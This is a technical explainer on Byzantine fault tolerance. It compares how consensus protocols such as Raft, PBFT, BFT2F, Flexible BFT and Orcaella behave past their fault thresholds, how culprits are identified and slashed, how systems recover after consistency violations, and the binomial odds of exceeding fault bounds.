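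Adding machines doesn't protect Raft from a leader that sends conflicting requests. With 101 nodes, Raft tolerates 50 crashes, but the leader can still send one request to 50 of the other nodes and a different one to the remaining 50. Tang and colleagues find that these two attacks cover almost all the ways to violate consistency in protocols of this family.

The risk matters because protocols of this kind are common. Tang and colleagues name etcd, CockroachDB and Consul, three data stores and coordination services, as users of Raft or similar protocols, and also mention prototypes of digital currencies for central banks. A node in such a system may send false information because its processor silently computes wrong results. Frank and colleagues cite a figure of about 0.01 per cent for such processors at Google, compared with an annual failure rate of 4 per cent for ordinary server faults.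 This suggests that assuming that nodes fail by crashing is right for the great majority of hardware faults, but the figures are little help in judging the risk from attackers.

### The Cloudflare outage of 2020

A component can also partly fail without any node sending false information. Lianza and Snook describe such a case in *A Byzantine failure in the real world*. On 2 November 2020, a network switch at Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for websites, kept running some of its control protocols but dropped some of the traffic passing through it. If the switch had failed completely, a second one would have taken over.

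When a switch connecting one machine of an etcd cluster malfunctioned, node 1 could no longer communicate properly with the leader, node 3, although both could still reach node 2. Node 1 treated the leader as failed and kept calling elections, in which it voted for itself while node 2 voted for node 3. The cluster used Raft, which accepts no new data during an election, so it was read-only until the switch recovered, six minutes after the malfunction began.

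Those six minutes led to an incident of six hours and 33 minutes. While etcd was read-only, two database clusters couldn't report that their main databases were healthy, so the management software automatically promoted a replica in each, without data loss. But a defect in the software made it rebuild all the other replicas after a promotion, and one of the databases, which handled logins, had too much traffic to run without its replicas. The success rate for requests to Cloudflare's API fell at times to 75 per cent, and its customer dashboard was up to 80 times slower than normal. The network that carries the websites' traffic was unaffected.

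No etcd node had crashed, and nodes 2 and 3 were a healthy majority that could communicate with each other. The cluster also did not violate Raft's guarantee under partial synchrony, which is that it makes progress once messages arrive reliably. Two additions to Raft help it cope much better with such faults. The first makes a node hold a trial election before a real one, and the other nodes reject it while they still receive messages from the leader. Node 2 would then have rejected node 1, and node 3 could have continued as leader. The second makes a leader resign if it can no longer reach a majority.

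Lianza and Snook originally called the fault Byzantine because the nodes had conflicting views of which machines were available. In a postscript, they accept other engineers' correction that it was an omission fault, in which messages go missing but none are false. Protocols can tolerate omission faults without the extra nodes that Byzantine faults require.

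## Can a protocol keep some guarantees past the threshold?

PBFT guarantees both consistency and liveness with f faulty nodes, and neither with f + 1. Some protocols degrade more gradually by keeping a weaker guarantee for some range of faults past the threshold, for instance that every honest node will hold either the right value or a blank. Others only move the threshold, tolerating more faults of one kind but fewer of another. No protocol can keep its guarantees for any number of faults, because if every node is dishonest, no honest node remains to contradict the false values.

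### A value or a blank

Vaidya and Pradhan (1993), in *Degradable Byzantine Agreement*, consider a sender that has to give one value to a group of receivers. Messages are unsigned but arrive within a known time. The protocol has two limits, m and u, where u is at least as large as m:

- With up to m faulty nodes, all honest receivers end up with the same value, which is the sender's if the sender is honest. This is ordinary Byzantine agreement.
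- With more than m but at most u faulty nodes, the honest receivers may split into two groups. One group holds a default value. The other holds a single shared value, which again must be the sender's if the sender is honest.

The default is something nobody can mistake for real data, such as a blank where the balance should be. Vaidya and Pradhan prove that such a protocol exists if and only if n > 2m + u, counting the sender. Seven nodes allow three versions:

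| Version (m/u) | Faulty nodes with full agreement | Faulty nodes with degraded agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 2/2 | 0 to 2 | none |
| 1/4 | 0 or 1 | 2 to 4 |
| 0/6 | 0 | 1 to 6 |

The condition a + 2b < n gives the same pairs of numbers, with quorums of five, six and seven. A node that falls back on the blank has in effect not decided, so m behaves like a limit for liveness and u like a limit for consistency.

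Suppose a fifth machine, S, sends the balance of 165 euros to A, B, C and D, with m = 1 and u = 2. Each receiver passes on the value it received, so each ends up with four reports. It accepts a value only if at least three of them match, and otherwise records a blank. If only D sends false reports, A, B and C each have three correct reports and accept 165. If C and D both report 900, A has two reports of 165 and two of 900, and records a blank. If C and D instead report 165 to A and 900 to B, A accepts 165 and B records a blank. But they can't make either machine accept 900, because that would take three false reports.

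The rule also works when S is one of the two liars. If A accepts 165, at least two honest machines must have heard 165 from S. Those machines report 165, which leaves too few others that could report 900 for any machine to accept it.

A device that acts on the machines' results can apply the same three-out-of-four rule. Vaidya and Pradhan give the example of a fly-by-wire aircraft, where a controller that receives a blank can warn the pilot. The computers could also repeat the calculation, which helps if the fault was temporary. With three computers and a two-out-of-three vote, two faulty computers could send the same wrong value, and the controller would act on it.

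The protection requires five machines here instead of four. The proof that four are not enough resembles the ring argument. Suppose S, A, B and C run a protocol with m = 1 and u = 2.

1. S is honest and sends 165 to everyone, but A is faulty and claims to have heard 160. B and C must accept 165.
2. S is the only faulty machine, and sends 160 to A but 165 to B and C. B can't distinguish this from case 1, so it accepts 165. With one fault all honest machines must agree, so A must also accept 165.
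3. S is honest and sends 160 to everyone, but B and C are faulty and claim to have heard 165. A can't distinguish this from case 2, so it accepts 165. With two faults A may hold only 160 or a blank, so the protocol has failed.

Machines need roughly synchronised clocks to notice that a message is missing, and without signatures they can't keep their clocks synchronised if a third or more of them are faulty. Vaidya and Pradhan therefore allow an honest machine to stop waiting for a message too early when more than m others are faulty. It treats the late message as a blank, so bad timing can turn a correct value into a blank but not into a wrong one. They also suggest giving the machines separate clock hardware, which is much simpler than a processor and should fail less often.

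Degradable agreement keeps a weaker guarantee when there are more than m faults, but loses it when there are more than u. It is most useful where machines can't sign messages. If they can, and messages arrive on time, the Dolev–Strong protocol already gives full agreement in a broadcast with any number of faults.

### A split that the liars must keep up

A blank is harder to use in a service that has to process one request after another. Li and Mazières designed BFT2F, a modified PBFT, for this case. It runs on 3f + 1 servers and gives PBFT's full guarantees with up to f faulty ones. With f + 1 to 2f faulty servers, it may stop, but if it continues, it provides what they call fork* consistency (pronounced "fork star").

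The idea builds on an older notion, fork consistency, which allows dishonest servers to divide the clients into groups and show each group a different history. However, every history must consist of genuine requests, correctly executed, and once two histories diverge, no later request can appear in both. The dishonest servers therefore have to keep the groups apart permanently, which is difficult if clients in different groups ever communicate with each other.

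BFT2F makes several changes to PBFT:

1. Each server keeps a fingerprint of its history, a short code that it recomputes after every request from the request and the previous fingerprint. Servers with the same fingerprint have executed the same requests in the same order.
2. A customer signs each request and includes the fingerprint from the last reply it accepted.
3. A server ignores the request if this fingerprint differs from the one it last sent to that customer.
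4. Servers include the new fingerprint in their final votes, and execute a request only after 2f + 1 of these votes match.
5. The customer accepts a result after 2f + 1 matching replies, where PBFT requires f + 1.

With four servers, the customer needs three matching replies, so C and D can no longer invent a balance on their own. They need A or B to confirm it, and an honest server executes only requests that customers have signed.

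C and D can still split A from B, so that A's history has the deposit first and B's has the interest first. A customer who last used the bank before the split then sends a payment. Her request carries the old fingerprint, which A and B both recognise, so both execute the payment. She gets matching replies from A, C and D and adopts A's fingerprint. Her next request carries that fingerprint, so B ignores it. The asterisk in fork* stands for this exception, which allows two diverged histories to share at most one later request from each customer.

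Closing the gap would take two exchanges for every operation, one to fetch the current state and another to sign a request tied to it. Li and Mazières prove that no protocol with a single exchange can close the gap and stay live with f servers down. But with two exchanges, a customer whose computer crashes halfway through can block everyone else, so Li and Mazières accepted the weaker guarantee.

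The promise is quite useful for the campus doors. An attacker who controls two of the four servers can delay the cancellation of a card and keep opening doors he should no longer be able to open. But he can't open a door he never had access to, and at least one honest server logs each entry. Li and Mazières expect people to notice within hours or days, when new cards work on some doors and not on others.

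A bank can still lose money, because the attacker with $1,000 in his account can withdraw it on both sides of a split. Fork* consistency allows him a little more. He withdraws $1,000 on one side, deposits it on the other, and uses the one shared request to make the deposit appear in both histories. He can then withdraw $1,000 from the first side and $2,000 from the second. This is still better for the bank than PBFT in the same situation, where two servers can fabricate any balance.

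Fork* consistency is nearly useless for railway signals. If each half of a split system tracks half the trains and controls half the signals, two trains can collide even though both histories are valid. Li and Mazières suggest adding a trusted device that increases a counter every few seconds, and an alarm on each train that sounds if the train stops receiving the increases. Fork* consistency doubles the time before the alarm sounds, because one increase may appear on both sides.

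At 2f + 1 faulty servers the promise ends. To stay live with f servers silent, a customer must accept the word of the other 2f + 1, and if all of those are dishonest, no honest server has any part in the answer. The operator can move this point by choosing a larger quorum. For seven servers, Li and Mazières' formulas give these options:

| Quorum | Live with up to | Fully consistent with up to | Fork* consistent with up to |
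|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (BFT2F) | 2 faulty | 2 faulty | 4 faulty |
| 6 | 1 faulty | 4 faulty | 5 faulty |
| 7 | 0 faulty | 6 faulty | 6 faulty |

With a quorum of all seven servers, one honest server is enough to prevent a second history and keep full consistency, but one unresponsive server stops the service. If the quorum is five and four servers lie, each of the three honest servers could end up with its own history.

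BFT2F preserves PBFT's liveness and needs no extra servers, but it requires more computation, mainly because it relies on public-key signatures where PBFT can use faster authentication codes. In Li and Mazières' tests on four machines, an empty operation took 2.24 milliseconds with BFT2F and 1.03 with PBFT. Copying, unpacking and compiling a small program on a replicated file system took 17.5 seconds with BFT2F, 28 per cent longer than the 13.7 seconds with PBFT. An ordinary unreplicated file server took 8.3 seconds. Li and Mazières call the slowdown modest, which seems fair for the file system but generous for very short operations.

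### Counting crashes and lies separately

BFT2F assumes that any faulty node can behave arbitrarily. Most faulty nodes behave in much more limited ways, and a protocol can exploit this if its designer guesses how many faults of each kind to expect.

The UpRight system uses two limits in place of f. According to notes on *Upright Cluster Services*, u is the total number of failures the system can have and stay live, and r is how many of them can be commission failures without harming consistency. A node commits an omission failure if it leaves out a message it should have sent. Any other failure, such as sending a false message, is a commission failure. The counting argument for quorums then requires n > 2u + r. With u = 2 and r = 1, the bank needs six machines. It would need five if both failures were certain to be crashes and seven if both might be commission failures.

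This suits a company's own data centre, where crashes are common and false messages are rare. The sixth machine protects against one machine that sends false messages, but a second such machine can break consistency even if all the others work correctly.

*Basilic* (2022) divides faults more finely, into t Byzantine nodes, d "deceitful" nodes that send conflicting messages to cause disagreement, and s benign nodes that fail to take part. (The paper writes q for s.) Consensus is possible if and only if n > 3t + d + 2s, so a Byzantine node counts as much as three deceitful ones, and a benign node as much as two. With seven machines, the bank can tolerate two Byzantine machines, or one of each kind, or three benign ones, or four deceitful ones and one benign one.

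No single setting covers all of these mixtures. Basilic is a family of protocols that differ in how many nodes each node waits to hear from. With seven nodes, waiting for five handles two Byzantine faults, waiting for four handles three silent nodes, and waiting for six handles the four deceitful ones. The operator has to choose beforehand, and may choose wrongly. If the nodes may disagree for a while and settle the matter later, the requirement falls to n > 2t + d + s, so seven nodes can include three Byzantine ones, but a customer may then see a decision reversed.

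A node may also send false messages to only a few others, perhaps because of a bug in one part of its code or a bad connection. Wang, Delporte-Gallet and colleagues calculate how many such nodes a system can tolerate on top of the fully Byzantine ones in *Beyond One Third Byzantine Failures* (2015). Suppose b of the n nodes are Byzantine, and m others can each send false messages to at most d recipients in a round. With unsigned messages that arrive on time, agreement is possible if and only if n > max{2m + d, 2d + m, b} + 2b.

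With 100 nodes, a protocol can tolerate 33 that are fully Byzantine and another 16 that each send a false message to one recipient per round, even if the recipient changes between rounds. Up to 49 nodes can therefore send false messages, but the one-third limit still applies to fully Byzantine nodes, and a 34th would be too many. The extra 16 are tolerable because most of their messages are true, and the other nodes can correct the false ones by comparing reports. With b fully Byzantine nodes, this takes b + 3 rounds, compared with b + 1 for the classical algorithm.

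### Customers who choose their own limits

Some protocols have separate limits for consistency and liveness, as the bank's five machines do with a quorum of four. *Optimal Sharding for Scalable Blockchains with Deconstructed SMR* (2024) describes several recent protocols that raise one limit by relaxing the other. When the number of faults lies between the two limits, such a protocol may stop, but its records don't diverge. Because every customer gets the same pair of limits, *Optimal Flexible Consensus and its Application to Ethereum* treats these protocols as a special case of a more general kind, in which each customer chooses a pair.

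*Flexible Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Malkhi, Nayak and Ren, 2019) presents an early protocol of the general kind. The paper introduced the "alive-but-corrupt" node, which attacks consistency but helps keep the service running if the attack fails.

In the Flexible BFT protocol, nodes vote on requests, and each customer decides when a request is final by counting the votes. Suppose 100 nodes use a quorum of 70 among themselves, and a cautious customer waits for 80 votes in each of two rounds. A conflicting request would need 70 votes, so at least 80 + 70 − 100 = 50 nodes would have to support both. The customer is therefore safe with up to 49 dishonest nodes. She will get an answer as long as no more than 20 nodes are silent.

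| Votes the customer requires | Dishonest nodes tolerated for consistency | Silent nodes tolerated for liveness |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 39 | 30 |
| 80 | 49 | 20 |
| 90 | 59 | 10 |

The same person might wait for 70 votes when selling something for $5 and for 90 when selling something for $1 million. Letting others use a lower quorum reduces the number of dishonest nodes a cautious customer can tolerate. If all nodes and customers used a quorum of 80, any two quorums would overlap in at least 60 nodes, and consistency would hold with 59 dishonest nodes, ten more than the cautious customer can tolerate here.

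A customer who trusts the network can use another rule and choose her own bound on message delays. She accepts a request once 70 nodes report that, for twice that bound after the request had enough votes, they saw no conflicting proposal and no change of leader. The wait is twice the bound because an honest node's vote can take that long to reach the others, and news of a conflicting vote cast before it arrived can take as long again to come back. She is safe with up to 69 dishonest nodes, but only if messages do arrive within her bound. The nodes never wait for it, so a customer who chooses a long bound doesn't slow down the others.

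Only liveness depends on the guess about the motives of alive-but-corrupt nodes. If they turn out to be fully Byzantine, they can stop the service, but they can't break consistency for a customer whose limit covers them, because the consistency proof already treats them as Byzantine.

A customer who underestimates the number of dishonest nodes may accept a payment that the service later reverses. Malkhi and colleagues point out that she can then raise her requirement and reread the same votes under the stricter rule, whereas someone using PBFT cannot. This corrects her view of the record, but it does not recover goods she has already shipped.

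Her mistake can also affect the others. The proof of liveness assumes that *every* customer has chosen a correct rule, because the model doesn't specify what alive-but-corrupt nodes do once they find someone they can cheat, and they might stop helping. Malkhi and colleagues expect that self-interested nodes would cheat the careless customers and keep serving the careful ones, but they leave the proof to future work.

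With Flexible BFT, the threshold past which guarantees fail differs between customers. Fully Byzantine nodes must still number fewer than a third of the total, or fewer than half for customers who can rely on timely messages.

### Orcaella: a fast answer or a safer one

*Orcaella* (Kokoris Kogias and Sonnino, 2026) counts crashed and Byzantine nodes separately and lets clients choose how strong a guarantee to wait for. The protocol assumes at most f Byzantine nodes and c crashed ones, requires n ≥ 5f + 3c + 1, and uses a quorum of n − f − c. A client can accept a request after one round of votes, two message delays after the leader proposes it, or wait two more rounds for a much stronger guarantee.

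The fast answer needs so many nodes because it skips the second vote. In PBFT, that vote ensures that enough nodes have a record of the first quorum. Without it, when a leader fails, the new leader has to determine from the nodes' reports whether any customer has already accepted a request.

With n = 99, f = 16 and c = 6, the quorum is 77. If 77 nodes voted for the deposit, at least 55 of the 77 reports the new leader collects come from those voters. Up to 16 of those may be false, so at least 39 reports support the deposit. A rival request can have at most 38, from the 22 nodes outside the quorum and the 16 lying nodes. The leader is therefore sure to keep the deposit if it requires 39 supporting reports.

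In the slower route, the nodes sign a checkpoint, a summary of the record up to that point, and then confirm it in another round. An honest node proposes only one checkpoint for each place in the sequence. Two conflicting checkpoints would need 77 signatures each, so at least 55 nodes would have to sign both, and a customer who waits is safe with up to 54 equivocating nodes. Kokoris Kogias and Sonnino give three settings for about 100 nodes:

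| Nodes | f | c | Offline nodes tolerated | Equivocating nodes, fast answer | Equivocating nodes, slow answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 16 | 6 | 22 | 16 | 54 |
| 100 | 12 | 13 | 25 | 12 | 49 |
| 101 | 5 | 25 | 30 | 5 | 40 |

PBFT with 100 nodes tolerates 33 faults of any kind. Orcaella tolerates a = 54 faults for consistency and b = 22 for liveness, which does not improve on the old bound, since a + 2b is 98, just under n. The protocol adds speed for customers who accept the lower limit.

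In tests with about 50 nodes in Europe, the United States and Tokyo, a version of Orcaella ordered transactions in a median of 257 milliseconds. Mysticeti, a similar protocol that needs three message delays, took 339. Waiting for the checkpoint as well roughly doubled Orcaella's time. Orcaella's speed advantage depends on geography, because a larger quorum is more likely to have to wait for a distant node. In one test with two crashed nodes, a nine-node Orcaella had to wait for Tokyo and took 378 milliseconds, while a ten-node Mysticeti could form a quorum without Tokyo and took 327. The tests included crashes but no lying nodes, so the figures for equivocation come only from the proofs.

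In the 99-node setting, if between 17 and 54 nodes equivocate, customers who took the fast answer may find it reversed, while those who waited keep theirs. Nodes that see two conflicting quorums halt and switch to a recovery procedure based on Dolev–Strong, which works only if messages arrive within a known time. Kokoris Kogias and Sonnino assume a deliberately pessimistic bound on that time. The service then restarts from the highest checkpoint with the same members, so the nodes that caused the split can cause another unless the operator removes them on the grounds of their conflicting signatures.

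## Can a system identify the faulty nodes and recover after a violation?

If nodes sign their votes, two conflicting decisions usually leave proof of which nodes caused them. The other nodes can then expel the culprits and restart from a common record, as long as fewer than two-thirds of the nodes were dishonest and messages get through during the repair. This repairs only the record and does not return money that someone has already withdrawn.

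### Signatures that contradict each other

Suppose C and D are the dishonest machines in the four-machine bank. A, C and D sign votes for the deposit as the first request, while B, C and D sign votes for the interest. Each set of three signed votes is a certificate, which anyone can check without trusting the bank. Anyone with both certificates can see that C and D signed conflicting votes, which no correct machine would do. A and B each signed only one vote, so the certificates don't incriminate them.

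With 3f + 1 nodes and a quorum of 2f + 1, two conflicting certificates share at least f + 1 signers. This overlap normally prevents a consistency violation, but if one occurs, it exposes more than a third of the nodes as faulty. A protocol has accountability if every consistency violation leaves proof that identifies at least f + 1 faulty nodes.

The proof depends on the two signatures being incompatible, and after a change of leader they may not be. Suppose A, C and D settle on the deposit while B is cut off. When B becomes leader, C and D send it signed reports of their earlier votes but leave out the deposit, so B proposes the interest, and B, C and D vote for it. The protocol sometimes allows honest nodes to vote for different requests under different leaders, so the two votes alone don't prove that C and D are faulty. They broke the protocol by sending false reports, and to prove that,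 an investigator needs the deposit certificate and the signed reports that B had to send out with its proposal.

### Details that decide whether there is proof

Sheng, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *BFT Protocol Forensics*, use three numbers, m, k and d, to measure how well a protocol supports such an investigation. If two honest nodes have decided on conflicting values and at most m nodes are Byzantine, the records of k honest nodes are enough to prove the guilt of at least d culprits. The table applies their results to 100 nodes with f = 33.

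| Protocol | Byzantine nodes, at most (m) | Honest records needed (k) | Culprits proved (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PBFT with signatures | 66 | 1 | 34 |
| HotStuff, votes include a view number | 66 | 1 | 34 |
| VABA | 66 | 1 | 34 |
| HotStuff, votes include a hash | 66 | 34 | 34 |
| LibraBFT | 98 | 1 | 34 |
| HotStuff, votes include neither | 34 | 66 | 1 |
| PBFT with authentication codes | none | no number is enough | 0 |
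| Algorand | none | no number is enough | 0 |

The two versions of PBFT differ only in how nodes authenticate their votes. An authentication code uses a key that the sender and receiver share, so the receiver could have produced the code itself. Suppose A and D show votes from A, C and D for the deposit, while B and C show votes from B, C and D for the interest. Either A and D invented C's vote, or B and C invented D's. The evidence is the same in both cases, so no investigator can tell which pair is lying.

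The HotStuff protocol reduces the number of messages needed to change leaders, partly by leaving out the signed reports that prove C and D faulty in PBFT. Instead, the new leader shows one earlier certificate to justify its proposal. A node that has committed itself to the deposit may vote for the interest only if that certificate is more recent than its own commitment. Each period under one leader is called a view and has a number. If every vote states the view number of the certificate that justified it, the signed votes of a node that switched without good reason prove that it broke this rule. If the vote contains only a hash, a short fingerprint of the leader's message, the investigator also has to find the matching message. If the vote contains neither, a dishonest node can refuse to produce the message, and nobody can prove what it was voting on.

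Whether the faulty nodes can be identified can therefore depend on one number in a message. Sheng and colleagues stress that such details don't affect a protocol's security or its performance, which they measure by message delays and the amount of communication. That is true for the HotStuff variants but slightly overstated for PBFT, where signatures take more computation than authentication codes.

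In Algorand, a blockchain protocol that selects its voters at random, dishonest nodes can break consistency just by withholding votes from some of the honest nodes. Those honest nodes then switch their votes, as the protocol requires. An investigator can't distinguish them from dishonest nodes that received the votes but claim they didn't.

The limit is 66 because 67 Byzantine nodes form a quorum by themselves, so the honest nodes may never see the votes that prove which nodes are faulty. LibraBFT, a version of HotStuff developed for the Diem cryptocurrency, avoids this because each block contains the certificate that justified it and nodes don't accept a block they haven't received. Any honest node that accepts the rival block therefore has the proof.

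Protocols that need only a bare majority of honest nodes provide much less evidence of who was at fault. Sheng and colleagues prove that a synchronous protocol with 2f + 1 nodes can never guarantee proof against more than one culprit. For example, suppose there are three nodes, A, B and C, and that B and C are dishonest. A and B reach a decision while C appears to be down. B and C then produce records of another run, in which A appears to be down and they reach a different decision. B took part in both runs, which proves that it is guilty. C's records can't prove its guilt, because an honest node that never heard from A would have the same records.

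The same scarcity affects Raft, whose quorums may share only one node. Tang and colleagues add signatures and extra records to Raft so that an auditor who inspects the nodes after a violation can prove at least one culprit's guilt. In their benchmark, the modified version reached 87.8 per cent of Raft's peak throughput, and its delay was 46 per cent (44 milliseconds) higher. In a prototype central bank digital currency running over long distances, throughput fell by only about 2 per cent. This is a low overhead for a system whose owner doesn't want to replace Raft, but the audit identifies the culprit only after the damage has occurred.

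### Proving that a node kept silent

A stalled service leaves much weaker evidence than a consistency violation, because a node that sends nothing may be dishonest or may have a bad connection. *Accountable Liveness* (Lewis-Pye, Neu and colleagues, 2025) quantifies the difference. Some protocols can identify the culprits of a consistency violation even if all but two nodes are dishonest, without extra timing assumptions. For a stall, a protocol that also meets the usual standards under partial synchrony can identify the culprits only if fewer than half of the nodes are dishonest and the network is unreliable less than half of the time.

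In this method, nodes blame one another whenever the service makes no progress. While messages arrive on time, no honest node blames another honest node, so a majority can never blame an honest one. When the network is unreliable, honest nodes may be blamed too. An investigator therefore looks at many periods, filters out some of the unreliable ones, and convicts the nodes that a majority blamed in most of the rest. With 100 nodes, of which at most 40 are dishonest, and a network that is unreliable up to a third of the time, the method is guaranteed to convict about 27 culprits.

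*Vigil* (2026) also treats accusations from a majority as proof. It counts silence towards only some nodes as an offence if the same silence towards all of them would have stalled the service, so attackers can't practise stalling it without being punished.

### Taking the culprits' deposits

Proof-of-stake blockchains such as Ethereum, whose nodes vote in proportion to their deposits (their stake), can use this evidence to make attacks expensive. *Design Choices in Tendermint BFT Consensus* (Taheri-Boshrooyeh and Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi, 2026) describes the rules of Tendermint, a protocol that many such blockchains run. A node that signs two different votes at the same step of the same round loses part of its stake, a penalty known as slashing. Each blockchain sets the amount.

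Tendermint doesn't punish the other kind of violation, which Taheri-Boshrooyeh and Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi call amnesia. Nodes vote for a rival block in a later round as if they had forgotten their earlier commitment. This resembles C and D concealing the deposit from B. The signed votes alone don't prove the offence. Tracing it would mean collecting the votes honest nodes saw and checking each against the votes that should have justified it. An attacker who breaks consistency this way therefore keeps its deposit, which considerably weakens the deterrent.

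Nodes that once held more than two-thirds of the stake can also withdraw their deposits and then sign an alternative history that branches off from the time when they still held that stake. Their signatures prove the offence, but there are no deposits left to confiscate.

Penalties for silence are milder, in keeping with the weaker evidence. In the Cosmos software, which many Tendermint blockchains use, a node whose votes are missing from too many recent blocks temporarily loses its place and may lose part of its deposit. When Ethereum can't finalise blocks, "inactivity leaks" gradually reduce the deposits of nodes that don't vote. *Accountable Liveness* describes these leaks as a heuristic for which its results provide a foundation.

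### Expelling the culprits and restarting

Even with proof against the culprits, the honest nodes must agree on whom to expel before they can restart the service. One might have proof against a node that another still considers honest, and if each continued with its own list of members, the service would split again. In much of the literature, an administrator handles this by removing the culprits and restarting the system by hand.

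Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden automate the repair in *Beyond Optimal Fault-Tolerance*. Their procedure can be added to any accountable protocol and uses two bounds on message delay. The ordinary bound, Δ, might be a few hundred milliseconds, and the service runs at that speed. The other bound, Δ\*, needs to hold only during a repair and can be far longer, even long enough to allow for communication outside the usual network. The bank might set Δ\* at one hour.

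1. Honest nodes pass on all the messages they receive. A node that finds two conflicting certificates stops processing requests and sends everyone a signed copy of its record.
2. The nodes wait two hours for the others' copies.
3. A leader proposes a list of culprits, with proof against each, and a record from which to restart. This must be the longest record contained in the copies of more than half of the nodes that are not on the list.
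4. The nodes that are not on the list vote, and the proposal needs more than half of them. If it fails, another leader takes over after eight hours.
5. The service restarts from the chosen record without the culprits.

The vote can be trusted because most of the remaining voters are honest. The attacker started with less than two-thirds of the nodes, so more than a third are honest. The list removes at least a third of all nodes, all of them the attacker's, which leaves the attacker with less than a third of the original number.

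The repair takes at most ten hours if the first leader is honest, and eight hours more for each dishonest leader before an honest one. Because the order of leaders is random, a long run of dishonest ones is unlikely.

The repair may reverse some supposedly final decisions, but only those less than 2Δ\* old, which is two hours here. Suppose A settles on the deposit at noon. By one o'clock every honest node has received the certificate and has also settled on the deposit, unless it had already received a conflicting certificate. In that case, news of the conflict reaches A by two o'clock. If no such news has arrived by then, all honest nodes have the deposit in their records, and any record that the repair selects will contain it. A cautious customer can wait two hours before treating a payment as irreversible, while everyone else still gets answers within seconds.

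### Why the limits are five-ninths and two-thirds

An attacker pays for each violation with the nodes it exposes. Suppose a service has 900 nodes and guarantees both consistency and liveness against fewer than a third of them. Ignoring rounding, an attacker needs 300 nodes to cause a violation, and the repair then expels those 300. Of the 600 that remain, the attacker needs another third, or 200, to cause a second violation. It must therefore have started with 500 of the 900, which is

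1/3 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 5/9.

The procedure fails once an attacker controls two-thirds of the original nodes. An attacker with 600 nodes still has 300 after the first expulsion, half of the 600 that remain, so the honest nodes no longer have the majority they need to agree on a repair. A third violation would require even more nodes, because the attacker would also need a third of the last 400, bringing its total to 19/27 of the original nodes, or about 70 per cent.

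No other procedure can do better, because Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden prove that no protocol can limit how far back a reversal reaches when an attacker controls more than two-thirds of the nodes, even if every message arrives on time. The service has to stay live when just under a third of its nodes are silent, so such an attacker can produce certificates without any honest node. The attacker could prepare a second history in private and publish it a year later.

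| Attacker's share of the nodes | Consistency violations it can force |
|---|---|
| less than 1/3 | none |
| 1/3 to just under 5/9 | one |
| 5/9 to just under 2/3 | two |
| 2/3 or more | no limit on how far back a reversal reaches |

The middle rows apply only if messages arrive within Δ\* during the repair, and they do not cover stalls. An attacker with 40 per cent of the nodes can stop the service by staying silent, and if it never signs anything contradictory, the repair never starts. *Accountable Liveness* suggests using its own proofs of guilt in the same procedure, which would partly solve this problem.

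The shares change if the service has different limits for consistency and liveness. With five machines and a quorum of four, the limits are a half for consistency and a quarter for liveness. By Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden's formula, an attacker with less than three-quarters of the machines can then cause at most one violation. For example, if C, D and E lie, they can help A settle on the deposit and B on the interest, with four votes each. All three have then signed both certificates, so the repair expels them and leaves only the two honest machines.

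### Why recovery needs a time limit

Without a bound such as Δ\*, no protocol can limit how far back a reversal reaches once an attacker is large enough to break consistency. Suppose C and D split A from B while the network blocks all messages between A and B for a year. A and B each make a year of final decisions, because neither can wait for a machine that may have crashed. When they communicate again, at least one of them has to discard that year's decisions. The network could block messages for longer than any fixed limit on reversals.

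Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden prove that the limit on reversals must grow in proportion to Δ\*. Their procedure achieves 2Δ\*, and they leave open whether another procedure could do better.

The blockchain design *BlueBottle* (2025) protects customers who waited for a checkpoint, much as Kokoris Kogias and Sonnino's work does, but it also expels the nodes that a group of guards agrees to blame.

### What a repair cannot undo

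A repair changes the system's records, so it helps only if the effects outside the system can also be reversed. After the service restarts, the bank can see that an attacker overdrew his account during a split, but it has already paid him. Similarly, cancelling an access card doesn't remove someone who has already walked through the door. Confiscated deposits can compensate victims for lost money if the deposits are large enough. Otherwise, the bank has to delay the irreversible step until the payment is more than 2Δ\* old, so it can't offer instant cash withdrawals.

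The repaired service may also be fragile. After the four-machine bank expels C and D, it has two machines and can't tolerate a fault in either. Someone has to add new machines before it is as robust as it was.

Finally, a conviction identifies a signing key but doesn't show who used it or why. If a hacker steals C's key, the evidence against C is the same as if its owner had planned the attack, and the owner loses the deposit. An accident can also produce this evidence. *When Can Stateless Recovery Defeat Byzantine Quorum Safety?* (Mallick and Chebolu, 2026) studies honest nodes that keep their keys but lose their record of past votes in a restart, using a simple protocol in which one round of votes is final. Suppose only D is dishonest. A, C and D vote for the deposit, then C restarts with an empty memory and votes for the interest with B and D. The bank now has two conflicting certificates,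 although the number of attackers is within the fault bound of one, and the overlap convicts both C and D.

Mallick and Chebolu show that when one honest node restarts this way in such a system of 3f + 1 nodes, any two conflicting certificates share exactly f Byzantine signers and the restarted node. Nobody can tell from the certificates which of these f + 1 nodes is honest. To avoid this, a node can save each vote to persistent storage before releasing the signature and refuse to sign anything that contradicts a saved vote.

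## How likely are more than f faults if nodes fail independently?

Suppose each of the bank's machines has a 1 per cent chance of failing during some period, independently of the others. With three machines and f = 1, two failures exceed the threshold. There are three pairs of machines, and each pair has a 0.01 × 0.01 chance of failing together, so the chance of exceeding the threshold is about 0.03 per cent. With four machines and the same f, there are six pairs, so the chance is about 0.06 per cent.

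In general, if each of n nodes fails independently with probability p, the number of faulty nodes follows the binomial distribution:

If each of n nodes fails independently with probability p, the probability of more than f faults is the sum of C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ over k from f + 1 to n.

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k nodes out of n, pᵏ is the chance that those k fail, and (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ is the chance that the rest keep working. For three machines the sum is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298.

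Both systems have a fault bound of one, but the larger is twice as likely to exceed it because it has one more machine that can fail. The fourth machine lets the bank tolerate one machine that sends false messages.

### Three good machines or nine cheap ones

Frank and colleagues apply this kind of calculation to Raft and PBFT. The table restates their Raft results as odds. Since crashes alone don't make Raft inconsistent, these are the odds that too many machines fail and the service halts.

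| Machines | p = 1% | p = 2% | p = 4% | p = 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 840 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 55 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 13,000 | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 220 |
| 7 | 1 in 2.9 million | 1 in 190,000 | 1 in 12,000 | 1 in 850 |
| 9 | 1 in 82 million | 1 in 2.7 million | 1 in 89,000 | 1 in 3,200 |

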